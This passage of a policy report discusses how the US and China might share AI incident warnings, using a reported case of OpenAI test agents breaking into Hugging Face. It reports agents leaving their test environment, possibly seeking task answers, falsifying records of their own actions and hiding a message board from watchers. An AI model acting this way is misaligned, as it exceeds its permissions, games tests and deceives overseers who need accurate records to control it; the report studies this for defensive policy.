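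| Model identity | Name, version, developer | Slightly, if unreleased | No | No | Name released models, and otherwise only the developer |
| Test set-up | Task, level of autonomy | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail | Yes | Share the purpose of the test only |
| Unpatched software flaws | Steps to reproduce | No | Yes | Yes | Withhold until a fix is available |
| Full transcripts | Supporting material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withhold, and paraphrase where useful |
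| Training method | Link to training data or model | Yes | No | No | Withhold |
| Compute and weights | None | Yes | Yes, in the case of weights | Slightly | Withhold |

Compute is the amount of computing power used for a model, and weights are the model's trained parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so no incident could justify sharing them.

Technical traces left by an intruder, such as internet addresses, account names and the names of malicious files, let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Security agencies are often reluctant to share these traces, because spies who learn that someone has spotted one will stop leaving it. This concern is weaker after an AI accident, because test agents that their developer has shut down will not change their behaviour in response. A human attacker might still learn something about what the victim's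 monitoring can detect, so the sender should include only what a defender would need.

Naming a victim can attract other attackers, for example if a hospital's passwords have been compromised and not yet replaced. The sector and country are usually enough for a first warning. Chinese victims are the exception, because Beijing cannot help an organisation that it cannot identify.

Software flaws are difficult to share safely. Chinese organisations may be running the same faulty program and would want to know. But anyone who learns of a flaw before it is fixed could use it in an attack, and Chinese rules on reporting flaws to the state make it likely that the government would learn of it early. The usual solution is to tell the software's maker. OpenAI did this with JFrog in July, and a Chinese customer could install JFrog's fixes on the same day as an American one. If attackers were already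 using a flaw against Chinese systems, Washington could still recommend a precaution, such as switching off a particular feature, without explaining the reason in detail.

### A sample notice

Suppose the AI incident channel had existed on July 21, 2026, and the US government had used it a few hours before OpenAI's public statement. A notice based on the table would have looked something like this one.

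| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Notice | First notice, 21 July 2026. Next update within 24 hours |
| Type of event | AI agents left a company's test environment without human instruction and broke into another company |
| Time and place | About 11 to 13 July. Both companies are American, but some of the servers may be in other countries |
| Severity | Serious incident. No known injuries or damage to critical infrastructure |
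| Harm | The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied some private data. Hugging Face has found no changes to its public models or datasets |
| Containment | OpenAI has stopped the tests. Hugging Face has closed the routes the agents used |
| Copies of the models | To be confirmed in the next update |
| Others affected | Inquiries continue. Organisations with Hugging Face accounts should replace their credentials and look for unfamiliar activity since early July |
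| Technical traces | List attached. You may forward it to companies for defensive use |
| General cause | The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. They may have been looking for the answers. This is an early assessment and may change |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both from OpenAI |
| Withheld | Software flaws, transcripts, test instructions, training method and compute |
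| Contact | Name and direct line of a technical officer, available at all hours |

The notice fits on one page and contains nothing that would help a Chinese laboratory train a model. It includes a line on withheld material because, without it, a recipient might conclude that the Americans had not looked at the transcripts or were hiding their existence.

The entry on containment is safe to share because the weaknesses it describes have been fixed. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company closed both routes by which the agents had run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. If either route had still been open, the notice should have said only that repairs were under way.

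In August, METR and Redwood reported a different motive. Washington could have corrected the entry without embarrassment, because it would already have marked the cause as uncertain.

An August update could also have given the full extent of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had complete control of at least one production machine. It also reported that inside OpenAI, the agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. This detail needed more care, because revealing that the credentials were exposed fails the defences test badly while they still work. Once the company has replaced them, the detail is a useful lesson for other laboratories.

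Some of the most valuable material for Beijing would come from OpenAI's study of what went wrong, and most of that passes the tests. For example, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. This finding would not help a Chinese laboratory build a better model, but a laboratory that runs hacking tests could act on it immediately by keeping more of its ordinary safeguards in place, or by isolating the test much more strictly when it removes them.

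The finding about impossible tasks can also be shared without giving away an advantage. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The practical advice is to give agents a safe way to report broken tasks, and OpenAI now trains its models to report them. An American official could pass on this advice in a sentence, and it would be odd to withhold it when the aim is to prevent a similar accident in China.

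### Transcripts and distillation

Requests for transcripts are the hardest to refuse because transcripts are the best evidence. A Chinese specialist who read several hundred would learn far more about the agents' behaviour than they could from any summary. But the recipient can also use transcripts as training data.

Distillation means training a weaker model to copy a stronger model's abilities. Somebody sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the replies and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The US government objects when a competitor does it without permission, and in 2026 it has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of this.

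On 23 April, Michael Kratsios of the White House sent federal agencies a memo about what he called "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaking models (tricking them into ignoring their safeguards) to extract proprietary information. The day before, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee had advanced a bill to authorise sanctions for such copying. The State Department then sent a cable instructing American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, and TechRadar reported that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

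The accusations became more specific on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies and the American models each had allegedly targeted, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. American officials added that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", in the words of a Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick (2026). This suspicion matters for incident sharing because the same government would receive the transcripts.

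China denied the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington had earlier said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July and the Americans accused it of distillation, the commerce ministry issued a statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. According to CSET's summary, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and, in the same statement, called distillation widespread in both countries. The ministry took the same position on 9 September. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common practice, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The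 spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

An official deciding whether to share transcripts does not have to settle who is right. The ministry itself says there is nothing wrong with distillation, so the sender has no reason to expect a Chinese laboratory to refrain from distilling from useful transcripts. A promise to use them only for safety would be very hard to check.

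The loss is easy to exaggerate, though. The campaigns that Axios describes involve millions of queries, whereas METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts. But these transcripts were extremely long, came from a model that outsiders had never been able to query, and contained the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI evidently thinks the reasoning is valuable. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it, and METR explains that OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property.

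The transcripts would fail the other two tests even if nobody trained a model on them. They record, step by step, how the agents attacked a company, and they show how the agents tried to deceive the people watching. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. A collection of such tricks would help anyone trying to defeat a laboratory's monitoring.

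When METR and Redwood could not print an agent's words, they paraphrased them and marked the paraphrase with curly brackets, so readers can follow the reasoning and see which words are original. An American briefer could do the same and quote the thirty public excerpts freely. If Chinese specialists wanted more, they could read selected passages in a room without making copies. That would largely remove the distillation risk, but someone would first have to take out the details of the attack.

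### What a warning gives away by itself

An honest report of a loss of control has to describe what the AI system did, so a rival who reads it learns what such a system can do. A laboratory that doubted agents could find unknown flaws and use several in sequence would learn from the Hugging Face incident that they can, and might spend more on building such agents. Editing the report can't prevent this, because the warning is about that ability.

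The knowledge is worth more the further ahead the sender is, and by late August it was worth little in this case. Anthropic and Meta had both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported, and OpenAI was predicting that open-source models would soon reach comparable capabilities. Secrecy would have protected the sender's lead for a few months at most. The knowledge would be worth more if an unreleased model did something that no other company had come close to. The sender could then describe the damage and the precautions without explaining the feat, and should leave out test scores because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, a numerical measure of a dangerous ability can guide a developer who is trying to produce it.

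Details that are harmless separately can also be revealing when combined. OpenAI described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood reported that this model accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. Forlini quoted OpenAI as saying that some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and OpenAI published charts in which cheating and unauthorised communication increased over a training run. A rival who combined these details might conclude that the model's unusual persistence came from how OpenAI had trained it and how long it could think, and had little to do with its size. That conclusion could be wrong, but it would be a useful lead for a laboratory with limited computing power.

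Names can leak in the same way. In its technical report, OpenAI withholds the name of "Organization 1", where agents used a customer's account, but its shorter summary mentions that agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. If Organization 1 is Modal, as seems likely, a reader could undo the redaction by comparing the two documents. OpenAI was more careful with the independent study, where it removed the second half of the name that the agents' main coordinator had given itself. Presumably a competitor could have learned something by combining the missing half with the other figures.

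Details that are harmless alone may be revealing in combination, so one team should keep a list of everything the government and the companies have already disclosed and check each new notice against the whole list. The developer's engineers should help, since a Treasury official is unlikely to know which numbers are revealing. But officials could use the risk of combination to block any disclosure, because almost any fact might matter alongside some other. Whoever objects to a disclosure should therefore have to explain what a rival could conclude from it. If nobody can, the detail should be shared.

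### The cryptographic weaknesses

A discovery disclosed in December 2026 fails the repeat-attack test more completely than anything in the Hugging Face case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, three days after the government's announcement. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery.

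The Hugging Face agents exploited mistakes in particular programs, which the makers could fix within weeks. The cryptographic weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so every system that uses the method needs a replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their systems to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations with older equipment will take longer.

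The danger will also remain after the encryption is fixed. The National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026). Somebody who has stored a rival's messages could read them years later, even if the rival has since changed its encryption. The usual rule of withholding a flaw until a fix is available is therefore not strict enough, because the method would have to stay secret for as long as the old messages mattered.

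Even the date of discovery is sensitive in this case, though it was the safest entry on the form in the July incident. The companies did not explain why they were withholding the timelines, but one likely reason is that a date would help a rival work out which generation of models first had the ability and how long the Americans had known about the problem. So the decisions in the table are starting points, and officials should run the tests again for each case.

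The joint statement still revealed that AI models could find such weaknesses, that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that the problem was unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, a branch of the newer mathematics. A Chinese cryptographer could use these details to narrow the search considerably. The companies and the government had little choice, because they could not persuade banks and hospitals to replace their encryption without admitting that something was wrong with it. They also argued that others might find the weaknesses anyway, since laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

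It is doubtful that any of this belonged in the AI incident channel. No system had escaped and nobody had reported any harm, so the discovery was not an incident in the ordinary sense. The three tests also would not capture everything at stake, because the sender's own intelligence agencies can use a weakness of this kind. To protect Chinese networks, Beijing needed the advice to change standards, which the Americans had already published.

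Publishing the remedy without the method had a drawback. In the days before the joint statement, "a week of conflicting warnings" unsettled financial markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. When people know that officials are withholding something, they tend to guess what it is. A foreign ministry that received a notice with half its fields blank would do the same, and would have less reason than an American investor to assume the best. Officials who plan to withhold the central fact of a case should at least agree beforehand on how urgent they will say it is, and use the same words in public and in private.

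## Who holds the information, and may they pass it on?

The US government has to be told about an AI incident before it can inform China. AI companies usually hold most of the evidence because they own the test environments, logs and transcripts. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI said one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The victim was a foreign government agency, but much of the evidence would have been on an American company's computers.

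### What Washington receives

No general federal law requires an American developer to report a loss of control, so federal officials depend mostly on voluntary arrangements. The most important of these are with CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. The centre has more expertise in this work than any other part of the government, but it cannot block a release. Testing a model also doesn't guarantee that CAISI would learn of a later accident, because it would depend on the company to report it.

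An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary arrangement. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. A model that crosses a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order explicitly does not create any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

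The administration finished the framework on time but has not published it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text. The government refused to release it at the end of October, despite an agreement reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's index of withheld records lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information.

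Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those seven pages include a request for companies to report incidents. The published order is about access before release. Such access would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack.

### California's reporting law

The clearest American duty to report comes from a state. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted, it lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

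- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

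Most near misses would fall outside the law, and the Hugging Face break-in might too. It injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Some agents did try to hide what they were doing, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably dispute whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

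A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If OpenAI had decided on 20 July that the law applied, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public statement. The 15-day deadline is soon enough for preparing a technical briefing but too late for a warning.

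The report is short and gives the date of the incident, a plain description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. California's public records law does not apply to the report. State officials may forward it to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Foreign governments are not listed among the permitted recipients, so the report would have to reach Beijing through Washington.

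As of December 2026, federal officials can expect to see some models before release and to receive any reports that California forwards, along with whatever victims and developers choose to tell them. Hugging Face called the FBI in July because it wanted help. Nothing published gives a federal agency a general right to a developer's logs.

### What Beijing receives

Chinese companies have much less time. The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, sort incidents into four grades and require reports on the top three. An ordinary network operator has four hours to tell the provincial branch of the CAC, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell its supervising department and the police. If the cause is still unknown, the company reports the basic facts first and adds the rest later. It must submit a full report within 30 days of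 dealing with the incident.

The grades measure damage to networks and data. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than five million yuan (about $700,000). A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might fall short of both thresholds, though other criteria could apply. An incident in which an agent deceived its developer but damaged nothing would probably not receive any grade. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content, which has little to do with loss of control.

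The 2025 national emergency plan covers AI more directly. Karson and Koh note that it places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi has called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This gives ministries a reason to prepare, but it does not specify which kinds of model behaviour a laboratory should report, or how quickly.

The CAC also learns about models by requiring security assessments and registration before developers offer them to the public. But Asia Society found no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with laboratories as CAISI does with American ones. The Chinese government may therefore hear about a damaging break-in by a model sooner than the US government would, and still know less about why the model did it.

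### China's rule on software flaws

American officials have a particular reason to be careful about sharing information on unfixed flaws. Under a regulation that took effect in September 2021, companies that make or sell software and network equipment in China must report a newly discovered flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. A fix often takes longer, so the Chinese government can learn how to break into a product while its users are still exposed.

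The ministry passes the reports to other agencies. In *Sleight of hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the sharing arrangements to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new rule. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it does not prove that any particular attack began with a compulsory report.

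Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent found a flaw in a Chinese company's router. The laboratory would want to tell the manufacturer, which would then have two days to tell the ministry. The same router might be in thousands of American offices. The US government would have to choose between keeping the flaw from the manufacturer and accepting that Chinese intelligence might learn of it before a fix was ready.

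The pressure to report goes beyond the rule's wording. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, and told the foundation that maintains it. The 48-hour duty arguably did not apply, because Alibaba had not made the software. The ministry still suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

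The regulation also bars people who find or collect flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into JFrog's software could warn JFrog but not CISA.

American intelligence agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own use, so Beijing has similar grounds for suspicion. But the United States has no general rule requiring companies to report every new flaw to the government. Mutual suspicion is another reason to tell only the software's maker about a flaw until a fix is ready.

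### What American law allows

Three bodies of law could stop an American official from passing on what a company has reported.

**Export controls.** The Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The date of a break-in is not technology, but an explanation of how a training method made an agent more persistent might be. Showing somebody a document or talking to them can count as an export, even inside the United States, so letting Chinese specialists read transcripts in a supervised room would not avoid the rules.

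Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient and the intended use, so it matters who is invited. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's leading centres for evaluating models, is on the Entity List, a US register of organisations subject to special restrictions. The Commerce Department can also act quickly, as it did in June when it briefly used the regulations to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

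The most useful exception is for published information. The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, which includes material on a public website. An American official could hand over OpenAI's August report without a licence. As a result, a company may be free to publish an account of an incident that it would need a licence to give privately to a Chinese ministry.

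Under a narrower exception for cyber incidents, the controls on technology for developing intrusion software do not cover the exchange of necessary information with people responsible for fixing an incident or coordinating the repair. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC, would fit that description much better than trade negotiators would. Other exceptions cover some official work with foreign governments, and the Commerce Department can license transfers that fall outside the exceptions.

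**Trade secrets.** A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime punishable by dismissal and up to a year in prison. The simplest solution is to get the company's written consent. An agency that disclosed more than the company had agreed to would also have trouble persuading other companies to report incidents.

**Classification.** The executive order on classified information applies to material that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own logs are not classified just because their contents are alarming. An NSA assessment of the same logs may well be classified. A federal employee who gives classified information to a foreign government's representative commits a crime unless the president or the head of the employee's agency has specifically authorised it.

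The June order could make this problem worse. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the NSA administers the classified benchmarks. If the government's best knowledge of a model comes from those tests, officials may be less free to discuss the model than the company's engineers. It would be easier to prepare a briefing by removing sensitive parts from the company's account than by trying to declassify an intelligence report.

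### What Chinese law allows

A Chinese engineer who wanted to warn an American counterpart would take a serious risk. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science, technology and economic development as well as defence. It also protects "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. An engineer may not know in advance how an official would label an incident report.

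The Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This clearly covers the FBI but not CAISI, though a cautious company would probably seek approval before sharing data with CAISI too. Companies also need to pass a CAC security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, which includes data that could endanger national security if leaked. Under the counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, anyone who passes on documents or data that concern national security also risks criminal prosecution.

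These laws restrict private contacts much more than government ones. Chinese officials can approve a disclosure, and a notice sent through the AI incident channel would already have that approval. But a specialist who is allowed to read out a statement may not be allowed to answer follow-up questions about it.

### The route between the capitals

Neither government has published a procedure, so the following route is a reconstruction from the rules above and the agencies' existing roles.

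| Step | American incident | Chinese incident |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Developer or victim | Developer or victim |
| First report | CAISI or the FBI if the company chooses, and California if SB 53 applies | Provincial CAC, or the supervising department and police for critical infrastructure |
| Assessment | CAISI, the NSA and the White House cyber office | CAC, police and CNCERT/CC |
| Permission | The company, the Commerce Department and any agency that classified the material | The ministries concerned and the secrecy authorities, with party leaders in a grave case |
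| Sender | Treasury or State Department | CAC, foreign ministry or commerce ministry |
| Recipient | CAC, foreign ministry or commerce ministry | Treasury or State Department |
| Warning to companies | CNCERT/CC and the industry ministry | CISA and CAISI |

An American company may never report an incident, because it often has no duty to do so. China requires reporting of a serious network incident to start within hours, but officials in Beijing may hold the report while they decide whether foreigners should know.

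### Who should run the exchange

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who understand frontier models have little power, and the powerful agencies know less about the models. The channel will have one of these weaknesses, depending on who hosts it.

The Treasury has the strongest claim in Washington because Scott Bessent negotiated the arrangement and has Trump's confidence. The June order also gave his department a role in designing the model tests, so it is no longer a complete outsider. But Asia Society warns that his small staff will struggle to coordinate the other agencies.

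Karson and Koh suggest the State Department instead, with CAISI providing the technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear notification centre, and its Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to deal with AI models that have advanced hacking abilities. Karson and Koh imagine a similar centre for AI, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

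CAISI is currently an unsteady partner. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's super intelligence centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the White House might speed up a decision to warn Beijing, but they would also make it harder to present the centre's findings as independent of politics.

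Moving the channel from the Treasury to the State Department would not separate it from the technology dispute. Both departments helped draft the latest restrictions on China, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

China's foreign ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart. Its arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, also coordinates its AI work and co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. However, the ministry cannot direct the agencies that regulate AI, and it relies on outside experts for technical advice. The CAC has the regulatory power and receives the incident reports. It answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits, so its warnings can reach the top leadership quickly. An American caller might then have to wait while the leadership decides how to answer.

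The commerce ministry also has a claim. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described the September talks in New York as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The ministry promised to continue the follow-up work under that mechanism. This suits Bessent and his counterpart He Lifeng, but a technical warning line would then depend on an arrangement that either side might suspend in a tariff dispute.

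CAISI has no exact Chinese equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Western specialists sometimes treat as one, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have had little serious contact with this community.

The most workable arrangement is probably a State Department desk with CAISI engineers on call, paired with a CAC desk that has a foreign ministry official attached. Bessent and He could keep political responsibility without taking the calls themselves. Karson and Koh proposed a similar arrangement before the trade teams took over, and their reasons still hold, because the people at each desk could understand a warning and act on it.

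Both desks would need advance permission to send a basic notice. Otherwise an American duty officer with an urgent warning at two in the morning would have to find an export lawyer, the company's general counsel and someone senior enough to release classified information. The agencies could approve the fields of a standard form once, and companies could consent to its use when they sign their testing agreements. Any other information would still need a separate decision.

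## How technical must a briefing be to convey the risk?

It is harder to convince a sceptical government that people could lose control of advanced AI than to warn it of an incident, because its officials will think of reasons why Americans might say this even if it were false. Technical detail matters mainly because it lets the officials check whether those reasons are plausible.

### Six levels of detail

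An American official could describe an incident at any of six levels of depth. The table applies them to the Hugging Face attack.

| Level | Hugging Face example | What the listener can check | What the sender risks revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | AI agents from one American company have broken into another | Whether its own networks show similar activity | How quickly the sender noticed |
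| Narrative account | The course of events from the first alert to the shutdown | Whether the events fit together and match press reports | Weak points in the company's response |
| Summary with measurements | About 700 agents, 17,600 actions and 41 servers | Whether the figures agree with each other and with other organisations' counts | The scale of the test and the model's ability |
| Redacted logs | Transcripts without the attack commands | Whether the agents did what the summary claims | Reasoning that a rival could train on, and clues about monitoring |
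| Questions between engineers | OpenAI staff explain why they let the test continue on 27 June | Whether the explanation survives unexpected questions | Details that nobody planned to share |
| Reproduction or joint test | A Chinese laboratory gives its own agents similar impossible tasks | Whether the behaviour recurs, and in which models | Test methods and the abilities of the models |

The September agreement commits the two governments to bare notices at most. A narrative is easier to follow than a notice but almost as easy to make up. Measurements are harder to fake when several organisations keep their own counts. Hugging Face counted the attackers' actions, while METR and Redwood worked from OpenAI's records, so a Chinese analyst can compare the two. Even a discrepancy can help, because an American who could explain why reports disagree about the length of the attack would sound more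 credible than one who was unaware of the disagreement.

The sender of redacted logs chooses what to show. One remedy is to let the recipient choose instead. Suppose Chinese specialists picked 20 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts at random. If one transcript in ten contradicted the American account, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of those. The two sides would have to agree on the redaction rules beforehand, because otherwise the Americans could black out the contradictions.

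A document covers only the questions its writers thought of. In a live session, a Chinese engineer could ask about 27 June and then follow up on whatever sounded odd in the answer. Unlike someone working from a script, people who were there can keep answering for hours. Such sessions are also hard to control, because engineers like explaining things and may say more than their lawyers approved. The visitors also reveal information through their questions. Asking in detail how agents hid a message board, for example, might suggest that the visitors had seen something similar at home.

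The briefing that the Center for American Progress proposed would have reached this level only if Beijing had sent engineers.

Reproducing the incident provides the strongest evidence, but even METR and Redwood could not do this because they could not run OpenAI's research model. A Chinese laboratory would not need that model, because it could give its own agents a hacking test with some impossible tasks in a sealed environment and watch what they did. An outline of the American set-up would be enough to begin.

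A joint test would be much harder to arrange and would draw objections from China as well as Washington. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations would be used to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. Beijing would probably refuse any test that required access to a model's weights or code. But there is some Chinese interest in exchanging safety information. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called in May for both countries to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and experience of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

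### Why detail changes belief

A made-up example shows how much checking can matter. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

A Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI poses a serious general risk of loss of control. If the risk is real, the official sees an 80% chance that the United States would present an incident like the Hugging Face attack. If it is not, the official still puts the chance at 40%, because Washington might exaggerate to slow China down, a company might exaggerate to impress its customers, or the incident might be a genuine freak accident.

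Now imagine 1,000 situations that look the same to this official. The risk is real in 100 of them, and the Americans present their incident in 80 of those. It is not real in the other 900, and the Americans tell a similar story in 360. Once the official has heard the story, the chance that the risk is real is 80 out of 440, or about 18%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

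(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

Suppose the Americans also provide logs the official's staff can check, and outside investigators have examined the case. A false or inflated story would be much harder to sustain, so the 0.4 falls to 0.08. The misleading cases drop from 360 to 72, and the official's credence rises to 80 out of 152, or about 53%.

The incident is the same in both versions and no more frightening in the second, but the ratio between the two probabilities rises from 2 to 10. The starting point also matters.

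| Credence before the briefing | After an unchecked story | After a checkable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% |

An official who initially gives the Americans' warning a 1% chance of being right will still think it is probably wrong, even after an excellent briefing raises that to 9%. The briefing might be worthwhile anyway, since a 9% chance of disaster is enough to justify some precautions.

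Logs would still leave 72 misleading cases, most of them real incidents that happened for unusual reasons. More transcripts from the same incident would do little to rule those out, but a second incident at an unrelated company, if equally well documented and completely independent, would raise the official's credence from 53% to about 92%. In practice the rise would be smaller, because leading AI companies build similar systems in similar ways and may share the same unusual circumstances.

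### Why loss of control seemed abstract in 2024

The Geneva talks are loosely consistent with this. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese had regarded misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how their country was using AI. The Americans had brought specialists but had no event like the Hugging Face attack to describe.

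The talks lacked trust as well as evidence. Sullivan also said that the Chinese naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in human-level AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. If he is right, China called the risk abstract partly as a negotiating position, and better evidence might have persuaded some participants without affecting what they said.

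These accounts all come from Americans who were disappointed by the talks, at least at the time. Sullivan was more generous in a January essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), writing that Geneva had produced no significant results but that both sides had identified areas of risk needing further work. The Chinese experts whom Geopolitechs describes ask instead why the United States does not regulate its own companies first if it is so worried, a question that technical detail would not answer.

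### What the Mythos disclosures changed

Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos in April 2026 are a better test, because they contained much technical evidence and reached both capitals at the same time. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published a technical account the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) lists, among other examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser.

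Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. These organisations could try the model for themselves. Anthropic did not release it to the public, who instead received a narrative with measurements and some examples.

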